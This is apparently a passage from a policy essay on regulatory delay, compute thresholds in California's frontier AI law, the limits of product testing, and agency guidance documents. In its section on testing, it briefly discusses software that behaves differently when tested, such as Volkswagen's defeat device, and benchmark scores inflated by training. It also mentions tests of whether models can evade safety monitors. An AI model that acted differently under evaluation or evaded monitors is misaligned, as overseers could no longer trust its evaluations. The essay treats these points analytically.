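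Former officials and outside experts gave GAO three main reasons for the delays. The first was the amount of evidence OSHA needs, because courts require it to show that a standard is technically and economically feasible in every industry it covers. To collect this evidence, staff usually visit workplaces with the owners' permission. Developing a survey and getting White House approval for it takes at least a year. When a standard would significantly affect small firms, a required consultation adds about eight months.

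The second reason was that judges review OSHA's standards under a stricter test than most agencies face. After courts rejected its first attempts to regulate benzene, OSHA took seven years to issue a permanent standard. Most agencies seem to recover better. Yackee and Yackee cite a study by William Jordan of 61 rules that the federal appeals court in Washington sent back between 1985 and 1995. In all but five cases the agency saved at least part of its policy, often fairly quickly.

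The third reason was changing priorities. A new standard normally takes about five staff, but in the late 1990s OSHA assigned nearly 50 people in its standards office to an ergonomics rule, meant to prevent strain injuries from lifting and repetitive work. Other standards had to wait. OSHA issued the ergonomics rule within a year of proposing it, and Congress cancelled it in 2001.

OSHA can also issue an emergency standard that takes effect immediately and lasts six months. It issued nine between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked five of them at least in part. One of the five was a 1983 standard that lowered the asbestos limit. OSHA estimated that it would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but the court found the estimate too uncertain. OSHA had not tried again as of a 2012 GAO report.

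OSHA's average time to finish a standard rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s. The accumulation of procedure alone does not easily explain that pattern. But OSHA finished only 10 standards in the 2000s, against 23 in the decade before. The averages also cover only finished standards. Officials had been working on a silica dust standard since 1997 and a beryllium standard since 2000, and neither counted towards the 93-month average.

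Standards were finished faster under outside pressure. The nine of the 58 that had a timetable set by Congress or a court took an average of 55 months, and the other 49 averaged about 100. Some of that gap may come from the choice of subjects, since Congress tends to step in when a hazard is already well known. Congress also excused at least three of the nine from steps such as public comment.

### Why the averages disagree

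Figures for the whole government are just as far apart. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016), by Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants more protective rules, used more than two decades of data and put the average for economically significant rules at 2.4 years. The average was 3.4 years for rules finished in 2015 and 3.8 years for those finished in the first half of 2016. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants fewer rules, published an analysis of 361 major rules from 2005–2014 in its magazine *Regulation* that found a median of 401 days, or about 13 months.

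Both groups took their starting dates from the Unified Agenda, and their results can both be right. Suppose five rules take 8, 10, 13, 36 and 144 months. The median, or middle value, is 13 months, but the mean is 42 months because one very slow rule pulls it up. Cato's data are skewed in the same way. Of its 361 rules, 46 percent took less than a year, while 40 took more than five years, including six that took more than ten. The median is the better guide to how long a rule usually takes, but it doesn't show how long the slowest rules took.

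The mix of agencies matters too. Many of the major rules Cato counted came from the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. That agency must update its payment rates every year and typically needed just over a year per rule. The EPA's air office needed two and a half years. OSHA issued only four major rules in the decade, and they took ten years on average. Cato also counted 22 rules that agencies issued without a proposal and before listing them in the Agenda. Leaving those out raises the median to 440 days.

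| Source | Rules counted | Clock runs from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yackee and Yackee | All Interior Department rules proposed in 1976–1990 | Published proposal | About 65 percent final within a year |
| Cato Institute | 361 major rules, all agencies, 2005–2014 | First listing in the Unified Agenda | Median 401 days |
| Public Citizen | Economically significant rules, all agencies, over 20 years | First listing in the Unified Agenda | Mean 2.4 years |
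| GAO | 58 significant OSHA standards, 1981–2010 | First public sign of work | Mean 7 years 9 months |

Annual average rulemaking times also leave out rules that agencies abandon. OSHA's silica standard, completed in 2016 after more than 19 years, raised that year's average, which would have been lower if the agency had given up.

None of these figures shows what caused the delay. Public Citizen found that economically significant rules took twice as long, 4.4 years, when the agency published an early notice asking for ideas before drafting a proposal. Legal Planet notes that this step may slow rulemaking, or agencies may use it for rules that were always going to be difficult.

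### Delay by choice

Agencies also delay on purpose. In *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017), Rachel Potter examined more than 11,000 rules from 150 bureaus. She found that agencies hurry to finish a rule when Congress, the president and the courts are likely to support it, and otherwise slow down and wait for a better time. Her results suggest that the work a rule requires does not fully explain how long it takes.

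Other evidence fits this. In 2011 and 2012, the Obama administration finished 61 major rules under its new banking and health insurance laws, by Cato's count. O'Connell found that agencies generally complete more rules in the last three months of a presidency. At OSHA, each politically appointed head typically serves about three years and brings new priorities, and the average standard takes longer to finish than two heads typically serve.

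It is hard to separate the effects of procedure from those of politics, as McGarity's critics would like to do. Each extra year of analysis makes it more likely that a rule will be stopped after an election or by a new agency head, and an official who wants to stall can order more analysis. The dates alone therefore don't show whether a long delay came from a burdensome process, a hostile administration or an agency taking its time.

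The measurements show a narrower problem than the word "ossification" suggests. Agencies finish most ordinary rules within a year or two of proposing them, and they can finish major ones quickly when Congress and the White House want them. Costly and contested safety rules often take most of a decade, unless someone with authority over the agency sets a deadline.

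## What fast change adds: moving targets and missing expertise

Slow rulemaking matters more when products change quickly. OSHA took 19 years to write its scaffold standard, from 1977 to 1996, but builders were still using scaffolds much like the old ones when it finished. An agency that took that long to write an AI rule would end up regulating products that are no longer sold. Fast change also makes agencies depend on people who understand the newest products, most of whom work for the companies that make them.

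### Too early or too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, a society could easily change its course, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. A British royal commission that looked into motoring in the 1900s worried most about the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

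Lawyers often discuss a related difficulty, the "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than the law can follow. People tend to confuse this with Collingridge's dilemma, but the remedies differ. Faster procedures would ease the pacing problem, but they would not have helped the royal commission, which would have had no reason to require seat belts even if it could have written a rule in a week.

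Courts can make the dilemma worse by demanding evidence that only widespread use can produce, as one did in 1978 when it asked NHTSA for more data from lorries already running on antilock brakes. NHTSA has since responded to fast change mainly by writing fewer rules. By 2017 software and electronics firms were moving into the car industry, and Mashaw and Harfst concluded that the pace of innovation had "reinforced the agency's rulemaking reticence". The agency preferred to issue policy statements that it called non-binding.

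AI policymakers face the same bind, known as the "evidence dilemma". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes it as a choice between responding too soon, which may entrench a policy that doesn't work, and waiting, which may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report argues that uncertainty is itself a reason to impose reporting duties early. California's frontier AI law takes this approach by requiring companies to disclose how they manage risk and to report serious incidents. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes the law's aim as building the evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology.

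I find this argument persuasive but incomplete. A legislature needs to know much less to require a report than to require a design, and a reporting duty that turns out to be pointless is easy to repeal. The reports also supply the early information that Collingridge thought was missing. But reporting doesn't stop a technology becoming entrenched while the evidence comes in, and someone must have the expertise to understand the reports. The legislature also still has to decide which companies must report before it understands the technology well, and that decision can become as outdated as a design rule.

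### How a compute threshold ages

For AI, lawmakers have often drawn that line by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. This measure is useful because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, and because more compute has generally produced more capable models. But the measure becomes less reliable as developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute.

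Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, on a single capability scale and modelled capability as C = k log F + b, where F is the number of training operations, k measures how much extra computing helps, and b is the quality of the training method. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models in the same family share a training recipe and differ mainly in how much computing was used to train them. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is roughly 6, developers each year needed about a sixth as much computing as the year before to reach the same capability.

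Suppose an agency proposes a rule for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and finishes it 401 days later, Cato's median for a major rule. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer could by then match a model at the threshold with about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about a seventh as many. Over the seven years and nine months that OSHA's standards took on average, the number of operations needed would fall by a factor of about a million.

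These figures are extrapolations, and the larger one is not a forecast. It would mean that 10²⁰ operations, which a single high-end AI chip can perform in a few days, were enough to match a model that once needed 10²⁶. Nobody has evidence that the trend could run that far. The yearly rate is also very uncertain. Ho and colleagues found anything from no improvement to a fiftyfold one across the three LLaMA families, and they had too little data to test whether the rate is the same for small and large models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which a panel of scientists prepared for governments, used a lower figure, threefold.

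| Assumed yearly gain in efficiency | Threshold out by, after 401 days | Threshold out by, after 7 years 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| None (low end of the range) | Not at all | Not at all |
| Threefold | About 3 | About 5,000 |
| Sixfold (central estimate) | About 7 | About 1 million |
| Fiftyfold (high end of the range) | About 70 | About 15 trillion |

The absurd bottom row is a good reason to distrust the whole right-hand column. The middle column is more useful. Even at the lower of the two main estimates, a threshold is wrong by a factor of three after an ordinary rulemaking.

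Ho and colleagues' figures also suggest how much a developer could achieve without crossing a fixed computing threshold. They estimate that better methods alone would add about 0.3 units of capability a year (the range is 0.1 to 0.5) if the amount of computing stayed constant, while the frontier advanced by 0.55. The central estimates imply that the developer could progress at more than half the frontier's pace.

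A fixed threshold can also end up covering too many companies, because firms well behind the leaders can afford to cross it as chips get cheaper. An agency can't easily fix one problem without worsening the other, since lowering the threshold to keep up with efficiency brings in smaller firms sooner. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made this objection on 30 November 2026 to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He said the leading models were at roughly 10²⁷, about 100 times higher.

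### The California line after 431 days

Four days after Sacks spoke, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a very different account of what the leading models need. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

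California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold President Biden used in an executive order in October 2023. Governor Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, 431 days before Anthropic's disclosure. If the computation needed to train a given model falls sixfold a year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations on the day he signed would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ by the day of the disclosure.

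The disclosure fits the direction of that estimate but can't confirm its size, because Ho and colleagues estimated how little computing it takes to match an older model, while Anthropic described how much it had used to build new and better ones. The disclosure matters more for the law than the estimate does, because the threshold was meant to identify frontier models, and within 15 months a leading company had released models that advanced the frontier but fell below the threshold.

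A developer might stay under the threshold on paper by leaving some of its computing out of the count. The statute guards against the most obvious way of doing this. It counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers) or other material modification, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. A company that keeps improving a model therefore has to keep adding to its total. Anthropic seems to count the same way. It clarified that its figure includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the web forum LessWrong.

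The statute doesn't mention the computing a developer uses outside the training of the model itself. A company can run a large model to write training material for a smaller one, or train the smaller one to imitate the larger. Ho and colleagues left models trained by imitation out of their efficiency estimate because the extra computing might distort it. It is unclear whether a court would treat that computing as part of "the original training run."

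Kaplan's word "most" allows for exceptions. In a reply to the LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, may well exceed 10²⁶. If so, Anthropic is still a "frontier developer" under the law, because one model above that threshold is enough to qualify. But the law's main duties apply model by model. For a model below the threshold, the company need not publish the safety information otherwise required at release, and the law only encourages it to report a serious incident.

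In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies voluntarily set common limits based on a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. These limits would not be legal thresholds, but they have the same problem. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the figures in Kaplan's reply. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost identical losses of 0.902 to 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A cap on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

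The later models had improved through reinforcement learning, which hardly changes the loss. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, dates a 90 percent acceleration in capability to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to that method. Because California's count includes reinforcement learning, it handles this change better than a loss limit would, but it may not cover the next one.

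Kaplan would replace the single compute threshold with several measures, including a capability score for the finished model and direct tests of whether it can evade safety monitors. These measures would be less likely to become outdated, but developers could no longer tell in advance whether the law would apply, as they can with a compute threshold.

The Institute for Law & AI had warned in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), its comment on the draft of the expert report behind California's law, that numerical thresholds are "particularly at risk of becoming obsolete" and would need updating. One version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The bill's drafters removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer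 Protection Committee (2025).

According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the law as passed requires the department to review the definitions and make recommendations. The first set is due by 1 January 2027. Only the Legislature can act on them, so the threshold will stay at 10²⁶ until it passes another bill.

### Tests that developers can train for

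A regulator could avoid thresholds by testing each product directly, as NHTSA does. This works well for lorry brakes. Engineers understand why a brake stops a vehicle, so they can learn a lot about how it will perform in other stops by measuring a few from set speeds. The brake they test is also the same one used on the road. Even if a manufacturer designs its brakes purely to pass the test, the lorry will still stop in a short distance.

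Automatic emergency braking is already a harder case, because the software has to detect a pedestrian before the car can stop. A carmaker could tune its software to the official dummy, which NHTSA describes down to its posture. But the task is narrow, so a system that reliably stops for the dummy will probably stop for many real people too.

An automated driver has to handle every situation on the road, and its worst failures will tend to come in combinations of events that nobody thought to test. Repeating a fixed test does little to reveal rare failures. The delivery robot must stop in each of 20 runs, but a robot that fails in 14 percent of its stops would still pass about one time in 20. Deaths are much rarer, so testing for them takes far more driving. American drivers kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, so an automated fleet would need to drive roughly 250 million miles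 without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it does no worse. A large software update would put that evidence in doubt.

A human driving test is also short and leaves out most of the situations a new driver will meet. It works tolerably well because a person who can handle a roundabout and a hill start usually has the common sense to deal with a mattress in the road. Nobody can assume this of software, which may do one of those things very well and fail completely at another.

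Software can also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen sold nearly half a million diesel cars in the United States with code that detected the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen paid heavy penalties for this fraud.

An AI developer can get a misleading score without committing fraud. Developers have a strong incentive to train their models on problems like those in well-known tests, and the tests stop distinguishing good models from better ones as scores approach the maximum. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks reach this point within years or even months of their introduction. They add that a model's score often depends heavily on the wording of the instructions, the software around the model and how much computing it may use to answer. An agency could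 standardize these conditions so that everyone who ran the test got the same result, but the test would then measure the model in a setting that customers may never use.

US carmakers certify their own vehicles before selling them, so they need to know the test in advance. In the 1972 *Chrysler* case, a court ruled against NHTSA, the US car regulator, for leaving too much unspecified. But an agency would prefer to test an automated driver or an AI model on new problems that the developer has not seen, much as a school changes its exam every year. That is difficult when the standard must be published, identical and repeatable, and these requirements also make the test easy to train for.

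The problem is growing as models improve. Testers at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in November 2026 that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, co-written by former AI officials from the National Security Agency and the federal standards institute, goes further, arguing that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment" and that a one-time certificate fails for a system that keeps changing.

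### Missing skills and missing access

Regulators fall short on technical questions because their staff lack the skill to understand a product or because the company withholds information they need, and the two problems need different remedies. The General Motors ignition switch scandal involved both. The faulty switch could slip out of position while a car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. A fund that GM set up accepted claims for 124 deaths. NHTSA staff twice considered the complaints and declined to open an investigation, and congressional investigators later found that the staff had misunderstood how the airbags worked. GM had also kept what it knew about the defect from the agency, and in 2015 it agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case.

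That year the Transportation Department's inspector general found that some NHTSA staff whose job was to interpret statistical tests had no training in statistics. The agency has since had to deal with automated driving as well. In February 2025 it said it had cut about 4 percent of its staff, and the *Financial Times* reported that the small office responsible for vehicle automation had been disproportionately affected. The federal AI testing body lost its first director the same month. In June the Commerce Department renamed the body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

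Pay makes such posts hard to fill. The main US federal pay scale had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025, when leading AI companies were advertising research jobs at $300,000 or more, not counting shares. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the largest models under the EU's AI Act, reported more than 125 staff in 2025, but that total included lawyers, economists and administrators.

Even the people who write about AI regulation are in demand. By the time the Carnegie report came out, one of the 18 writers and advisers it lists had moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI, and a third to the California government office that receives companies' incident reports.

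The UK showed that a government can recruit AI experts quickly if it chooses to. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, led the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute in 2023. He reported that when he arrived, the responsible department had one full-time frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. About three months later, the team had 50 years of combined experience. The government gave the taskforce an initial £100 million, let it hire from the AI companies, and offered technical staff far more than the civil service normally pays, with advertised packages of up to £145,000.

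Ministers also set it up as a research body, not a regulator. This probably helped it recruit, since its staff could test models instead of writing and defending rules. But ministers gave it no legal power to demand models, so it tested the models companies agreed to provide.

Even skilled evaluators are limited if they have no right of access. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, companies decide release by release whether to let outsiders test a model, and usually require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up research at the company. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential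 information from helping its competitors. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers can tell that important evidence is missing but can't check the conclusions against it.

Much of the evidence METR did see had several plausible interpretations, and neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. Better access would not have resolved this uncertainty.

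Anthropic itself has complained that the public cannot see what goes on inside AI companies. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed independent evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, to verify safety practices and report incidents. This would be much better than occasional visits, but the commitment is voluntary, and nothing in the plan as described would stop the company from ending it.

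Only the developer knows for certain how much computing went into a model, so outsiders can't be sure whether it meets the compute threshold in California's law. The law requires developers to publish details of each new frontier model, including its languages, intended uses and release date, but not the amount of computing used. Outside observers have had to rely on estimates and on what companies choose to tell them. In 2025 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, learned that Claude Sonnet 3.7 fell below 10²⁶ because Anthropic contacted him after he published an article about it (quoted in Willison, 2025). Outside estimates for the 2026 models were far too high until Anthropic corrected them.

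California's law tells the Department of Technology to consider, in its yearly review, whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered. Outside verification would bring the state closer to the position of NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator, which can buy any car on the market and crash it. An AI regulator can't buy a model that a company uses only internally, so without a legal right to inspect, it will see only what the company decides to show.

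## Guidance documents: advice that firms often treat as binding

An agency that cannot finish a rule in time can still publish its opinion, and agencies constantly do so in circulars, manuals, letters and lists of frequently asked questions. *Guidance Documents Invite Backdoor Rulemaking*, published by the Pacific Legal Foundation, a law firm that opposes much federal regulation, puts the total at almost 110,000 documents in 2022, up 46 percent in two years. Firms are formally free to ignore these documents, but a drug company would be foolish to do so, and a small building contractor may never have heard of the ones that concern it.

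### When a court treats guidance as a rule

Critics fear that an agency will avoid notice and comment by calling a rule guidance. In 2000, a court stopped an agency from doing this.

In 1992 the EPA issued a rule, after public comment, on air pollution permits for factories and power stations. If an emission standard set no regular testing, the state office that wrote the permit had to add some. In September 1998 two EPA officials signed a 19-page guidance document that told state offices to also judge whether the testing in most existing standards was good enough, and to demand more where it was not. Power companies and trade groups for the chemical and oil industries sued. They said a single smokestack test could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a day or more.

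In *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), the EPA argued that its guidance document was not binding, citing a closing paragraph that called its policies "intended solely as guidance". The D.C. Circuit dismissed that paragraph as boilerplate that the EPA had put in all its guidance since 1991. The court held that a document is binding "for all practical purposes" if the agency treats it like a rule in the field, bases enforcement on it, or leads firms or state officials to believe that it will reject permits that depart from it. State officials were already citing the document to insist on new monitoring equipment. The court struck the guidance down because the EPA had in effect amended its 1992 rule without following the procedure for amending a rule.

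In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* (2015), the Supreme Court made it easier for agencies to change how they read their own regulations. The Labor Department had told the mortgage industry in 2006 that loan officers were exempt from overtime pay. In 2010 it withdrew that opinion and said the opposite, without asking for comments. Since 1997 the D.C. Circuit had required notice and comment before an agency made a big change to such a reading. All nine justices rejected that requirement. They reasoned that because an agency can adopt a reading without comments, it can also reverse one without them. Courts can still overturn an arbitrary change, and Congress can protect firms that relied on the old reading.

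Under *Perez*, an agency cannot create a new duty and call it an interpretation. The mortgage bankers argued that the Labor Department had done this, but too late for the Court to consider it. The test from *Appalachian Power* therefore survives, though judges apply it narrowly. *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (Parrillo, 2019) reviewed the cases and found that judges look mainly for mandatory words such as "shall". It found only one appeals court decision that clearly rested on officials' rigid behaviour alone. Agency lawyers have learned to remove mandatory words before publication, so the main effect of the case law may be that many guidance documents now say "should" instead.

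The first Trump administration also tried to limit guidance, ordering agencies to publish it and treat it as non-binding in practice as well as in law. The Biden administration revoked the order, and a Justice Department rule lifting restrictions on guidance remains in effect, according to *Backdoor rulemaking*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that argues for restoring the limits.

### Why firms follow advice they could ignore

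Parrillo also interviewed 135 people in 2016 and 2017 about how guidance works day to day. About half worked in industry, a quarter were career officials, and most of the rest came from advocacy groups and unions. He found them by asking each person to suggest others, so the interviews can't show how often firms follow guidance, but they are much better evidence of why firms follow it.

Firms feel the most pressure to follow guidance when they need an agency's permission. A company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and preparing the drug and its studies can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A former senior FDA official told Parrillo that the way to win approval is to find out what the FDA wants, then "do it and don't argue". Another former official said that when a company asks to do its studies differently from the guidance, the FDA often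 says yes but adds that the change "will be a review issue". The company then learns whether the studies are acceptable only after it has paid for them.

The prospect of delay pushes firms to follow guidance as much as the prospect of refusal does. A carmaker cannot ship a new model until the EPA certifies its exhaust emissions, and a slow answer may let a competitor get ahead, so carmakers do what the certification office wants. Pulp mills have to renew their air permits every five years, but they push back much harder because the old permit stays valid while they wait. Pesticide makers run whatever studies the EPA recommends before it registers a product. Once they have the registration, an EPA official said, they are in a strong position to say "thanks, we're not interested".

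Banks follow guidance because their examiners keep coming back. No bank can obey every rule all the time, so it wants examiners to believe that its mistakes were honest. A former senior Federal Reserve official advised banks never to tell an examiner that a document was "only guidance". But a former consultant to the industry thought a bank might antagonise its regulator over a line of business worth $100 million, though not over one worth $10 million or $20 million.

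Firms also follow guidance because they fear punishment, at least where the punishment could end the business. The federal health department can exclude a hospital from Medicare, and Parrillo lists three hospitals that closed soon after being excluded. Large firms also employ compliance officers, whose careers depend partly on staying on good terms with the agency.

Most employers that OSHA regulates feel none of these pressures. They don't need OSHA's approval for anything, and the agency has so few inspectors that it could visit each workplace only about once a century. John Newquist, who spent 29 years at the agency, said that the average construction company followed OSHA's guidance "not at all". Oil refineries and chemical plants did read it, because they had safety experts and strong trade associations.

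In an influential 1992 article, the law professor Robert Anthony accused agencies of deliberately using guidance to coerce firms. Parrillo thinks this misplaces the blame. Firms comply because of the approvals and inspections that Congress created, and they would do so whatever officials intended. Officials should listen when a firm proposes another approach, and they often don't, but Parrillo mostly blames practical obstacles. Granting an exception takes staff time, and the firm's competitors will complain of favouritism or demand the same exception.

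He makes a good case about where the pressure comes from. His evidence on officials' motives is weaker, because 35 of the 135 interviewees were serving officials and another 58 had once worked for an agency.

### Raso's test for evasion

In *Strategic or Sincere?* (Raso, 2010), Connor Raso looked for statistical evidence that agency heads used guidance to escape scrutiny. He reasoned that if they did, the ratio of guidance to rules would rise when scrutiny was most threatening. He calculated this ratio for the EPA, the FDA, OSHA, the tax authority and the communications regulator from 1996 to 2006.

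The ratio of guidance documents to rules didn't match the theory's predictions. It rose from 3.5 in a president's first year to 11.4 in the third, then fell to 2.3 in the eighth, whereas the theory predicts a peak at the end of a presidency, when no time remains to finish a rule. The ratio was somewhat higher when different parties controlled Congress and the White House (9.4 against 7.0), but that difference could easily be due to chance. It fell slightly in years when Congress held more hearings on an agency or the agency faced more lawsuits.

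Raso then counted the documents that agencies had classed as "significant" under a White House order. He found 723 in effect at 15 departments and agencies in August 2008, compared with 9,338 significant rules that the same bodies had issued since 1993. He also argued that a new president's appointees would quickly rewrite guidance that reflected the previous administration's politics. President George W. Bush's appointees had changed 103 of the 723, or 14 percent (Raso's text gives 11.8 percent, which does not match his table). Of these, 69 were at the Transportation Department, mostly on technical matters such as aircraft safety. He concluded that agencies do not often use guidance to avoid making rules.

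The finding makes it unlikely that agencies broadly avoid rulemaking by issuing guidance instead, but it has gaps. The count of significant documents leaves out the FDA, which relies heavily on guidance, and all the independent agencies. Agencies also decided which of their own documents were significant, although the White House could check them. Raso's account of agency incentives provides another explanation for the fall in guidance at the end of a presidency. A departing official who wants a policy to last will prefer a rule, because a successor can cancel guidance almost at once.

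### Farm antibiotics and medical devices

The FDA's most successful use of guidance concerned antibiotics for farm animals. Farmers had long put these drugs in the feed and water of whole herds and flocks to make the animals grow faster, a practice that encourages bacteria to become resistant to drugs people need. In 1977 the FDA proposed to withdraw its approval of some of these uses, but it never finished, partly because the manufacturers had a legal right to formal hearings.

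In December 2013 the FDA instead issued Guidance 213, *New Animal Drugs and New Animal Drug Combination Products* (FDA, 2013), which recommended that manufacturers remove growth promotion from the labels of medically important antibiotics and put the remaining uses under a vet's supervision. Every page carries the heading "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations". The FDA gave companies three months to say whether they would take part and three years to make the changes.

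By July 2016 every affected company had agreed in writing, according to PoultryMed's *FDA: Judicious use of antimicrobials in food-producing animals* (2016). On 3 January 2017 the FDA announced that the companies had changed or withdrawn all the affected approvals, as Food Safety News' *Drug companies delete growth uses from animal drug labels* (2017) reported. Companies gave up 84 of the 292 approvals entirely, according to the trade publication Food Dive. They moved more than 90 drugs given in drinking water to prescription and 115 drugs given in feed to a similar system of vets' orders.

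These voluntary changes produced duties that the FDA can enforce. An animal drug's label is part of its approval, and federal law forbids anyone, even a vet, to use medicated feed in a way the label does not allow. Once a company had deleted the growth claim, a farmer who used the drug in feed for growth was breaking the law, although the FDA had never written a rule against it. The company could not put the claim back without the FDA's agreement. The FDA still had to revise its binding regulations on vets' feed orders through ordinary rulemaking to make the new system workable.

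Sales of medically important antibiotics for farm animals, measured by weight, fell by a third in 2017 to 43 percent below their 2015 peak, then rose 9 percent in 2018. The guidance probably caused much of the fall, but several large chicken companies were already cutting back to please customers. The FDA still allowed preventive use in animals at risk of a specific disease, so some farmers may have kept giving similar doses for a different stated reason.

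Advice on medical device security took longer to become law. In October 2014 the FDA published guidance on what device makers should say about protection against hackers when they apply to sell a device, and in December 2016 it added guidance on fixing weaknesses found after sale. The agency had leverage over applications because reviewers could delay them while asking for more information. It had much less leverage over pumps and monitors already in hospitals. Two experts from Public Citizen's health research group told Parrillo that industry compliance also becomes a serious problem with drugs once they are on the market.

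Congress dealt with both stages in a law signed on 29 December 2022. A company that applies to sell a device with software and an internet connection must now submit a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after sale, and a list of the device's software components. It must also maintain processes that keep the device reasonably secure, and supply updates and patches. The FDA can take a company to court for failing to do so. The law applies only to applications made from 29 March 2023, so a hospital may keep using older equipment for years under the old voluntary advice.

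### Car screens and self-driving cars

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA has no approval to withhold from those that ignore its guidance. In its April 2013 guidance on driver distraction, the agency recommended that drivers be able to complete any task on a built-in screen with glances of no more than two seconds each and 12 seconds in total. It also recommended that carmakers block some activities, such as typing text messages, while the car is moving.

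NHTSA gave three reasons for not writing a rule. Research on distraction was still under way, the technology was changing so quickly that a fixed rule might run into unforeseen problems, and the agency lacked the data to estimate a rule's costs and benefits. It would have needed those estimates for White House review of a rule, but not to issue guidelines. The third reason closely fits McGarity's account of ossification, because NHTSA believed the guidelines would make driving safer and said this belief was enough to justify guidelines but not a rule.

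Carmakers could ignore the guidelines at little risk, and many did. In 2017 researchers at the University of Utah tested 30 new vehicles for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity linked to the AAA motoring club. They rated 23 of the built-in systems as placing high or very high demands on drivers. Entering a destination took drivers an average of 40 seconds.

NHTSA used the same approach for self-driving cars. In September 2016 it asked developers to send it a letter covering 15 safety topics. It also suggested that Congress might consider giving it the power to approve such cars before sale, which Congress has not done. A year later, under a new administration, it cut the list to 12 topics and invited developers to publish a "voluntary safety self-assessment" instead. It said that it could not compel anyone to submit one, and that nobody had to wait for its approval before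 testing.

A self-assessment describes where and in what conditions the system can drive, how it detects other road users, what it does when something fails, and how the company tested it. NHTSA asked for descriptions rather than test results, so outsiders can seldom check how well a company does what it describes. Waymo, Google's sister company, published the first self-assessment, a 43-page report, in October 2017. Uber published its first in November 2018, eight months after its test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

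By November 2019, 16 developers had published a self-assessment, while California alone had given more than 60 companies permits to test. That month the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but can't write rules, finished its inquiry into the Tempe death and recommended that NHTSA make the self-assessments compulsory and set up a process for evaluating them. NHTSA did neither, although in 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes.

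NHTSA's main threat was the recall. Mashaw and Harfst noted in 2017 that the agency suggested it could back its non-binding policy statements with recalls, and they expected this combination to end up in court. A recall would still require NHTSA to show that a particular vehicle had a safety defect, and a company's failure to write a self-assessment does not make its car defective.

Carmakers were among those pushing hardest for binding federal standards. Under the 1966 Act, once a federal safety standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, any state standard on that aspect must be identical to it. Guidance has no such effect, so each state remains free to write its own rules. In autumn 2016 California drafted rules that would have made the federal safety assessment compulsory there, and carmakers protested. NHTSA's 2017 guidance urged states not to turn its advice into law, but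 states were not required to comply.

In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill, supported by carmakers, that would have barred states from regulating how self-driving cars perform and required developers to submit safety assessments to NHTSA. The Senate never passed it. The industry was willing to accept a federal requirement in return for protection from 50 sets of state rules, which a guidance document could not provide.

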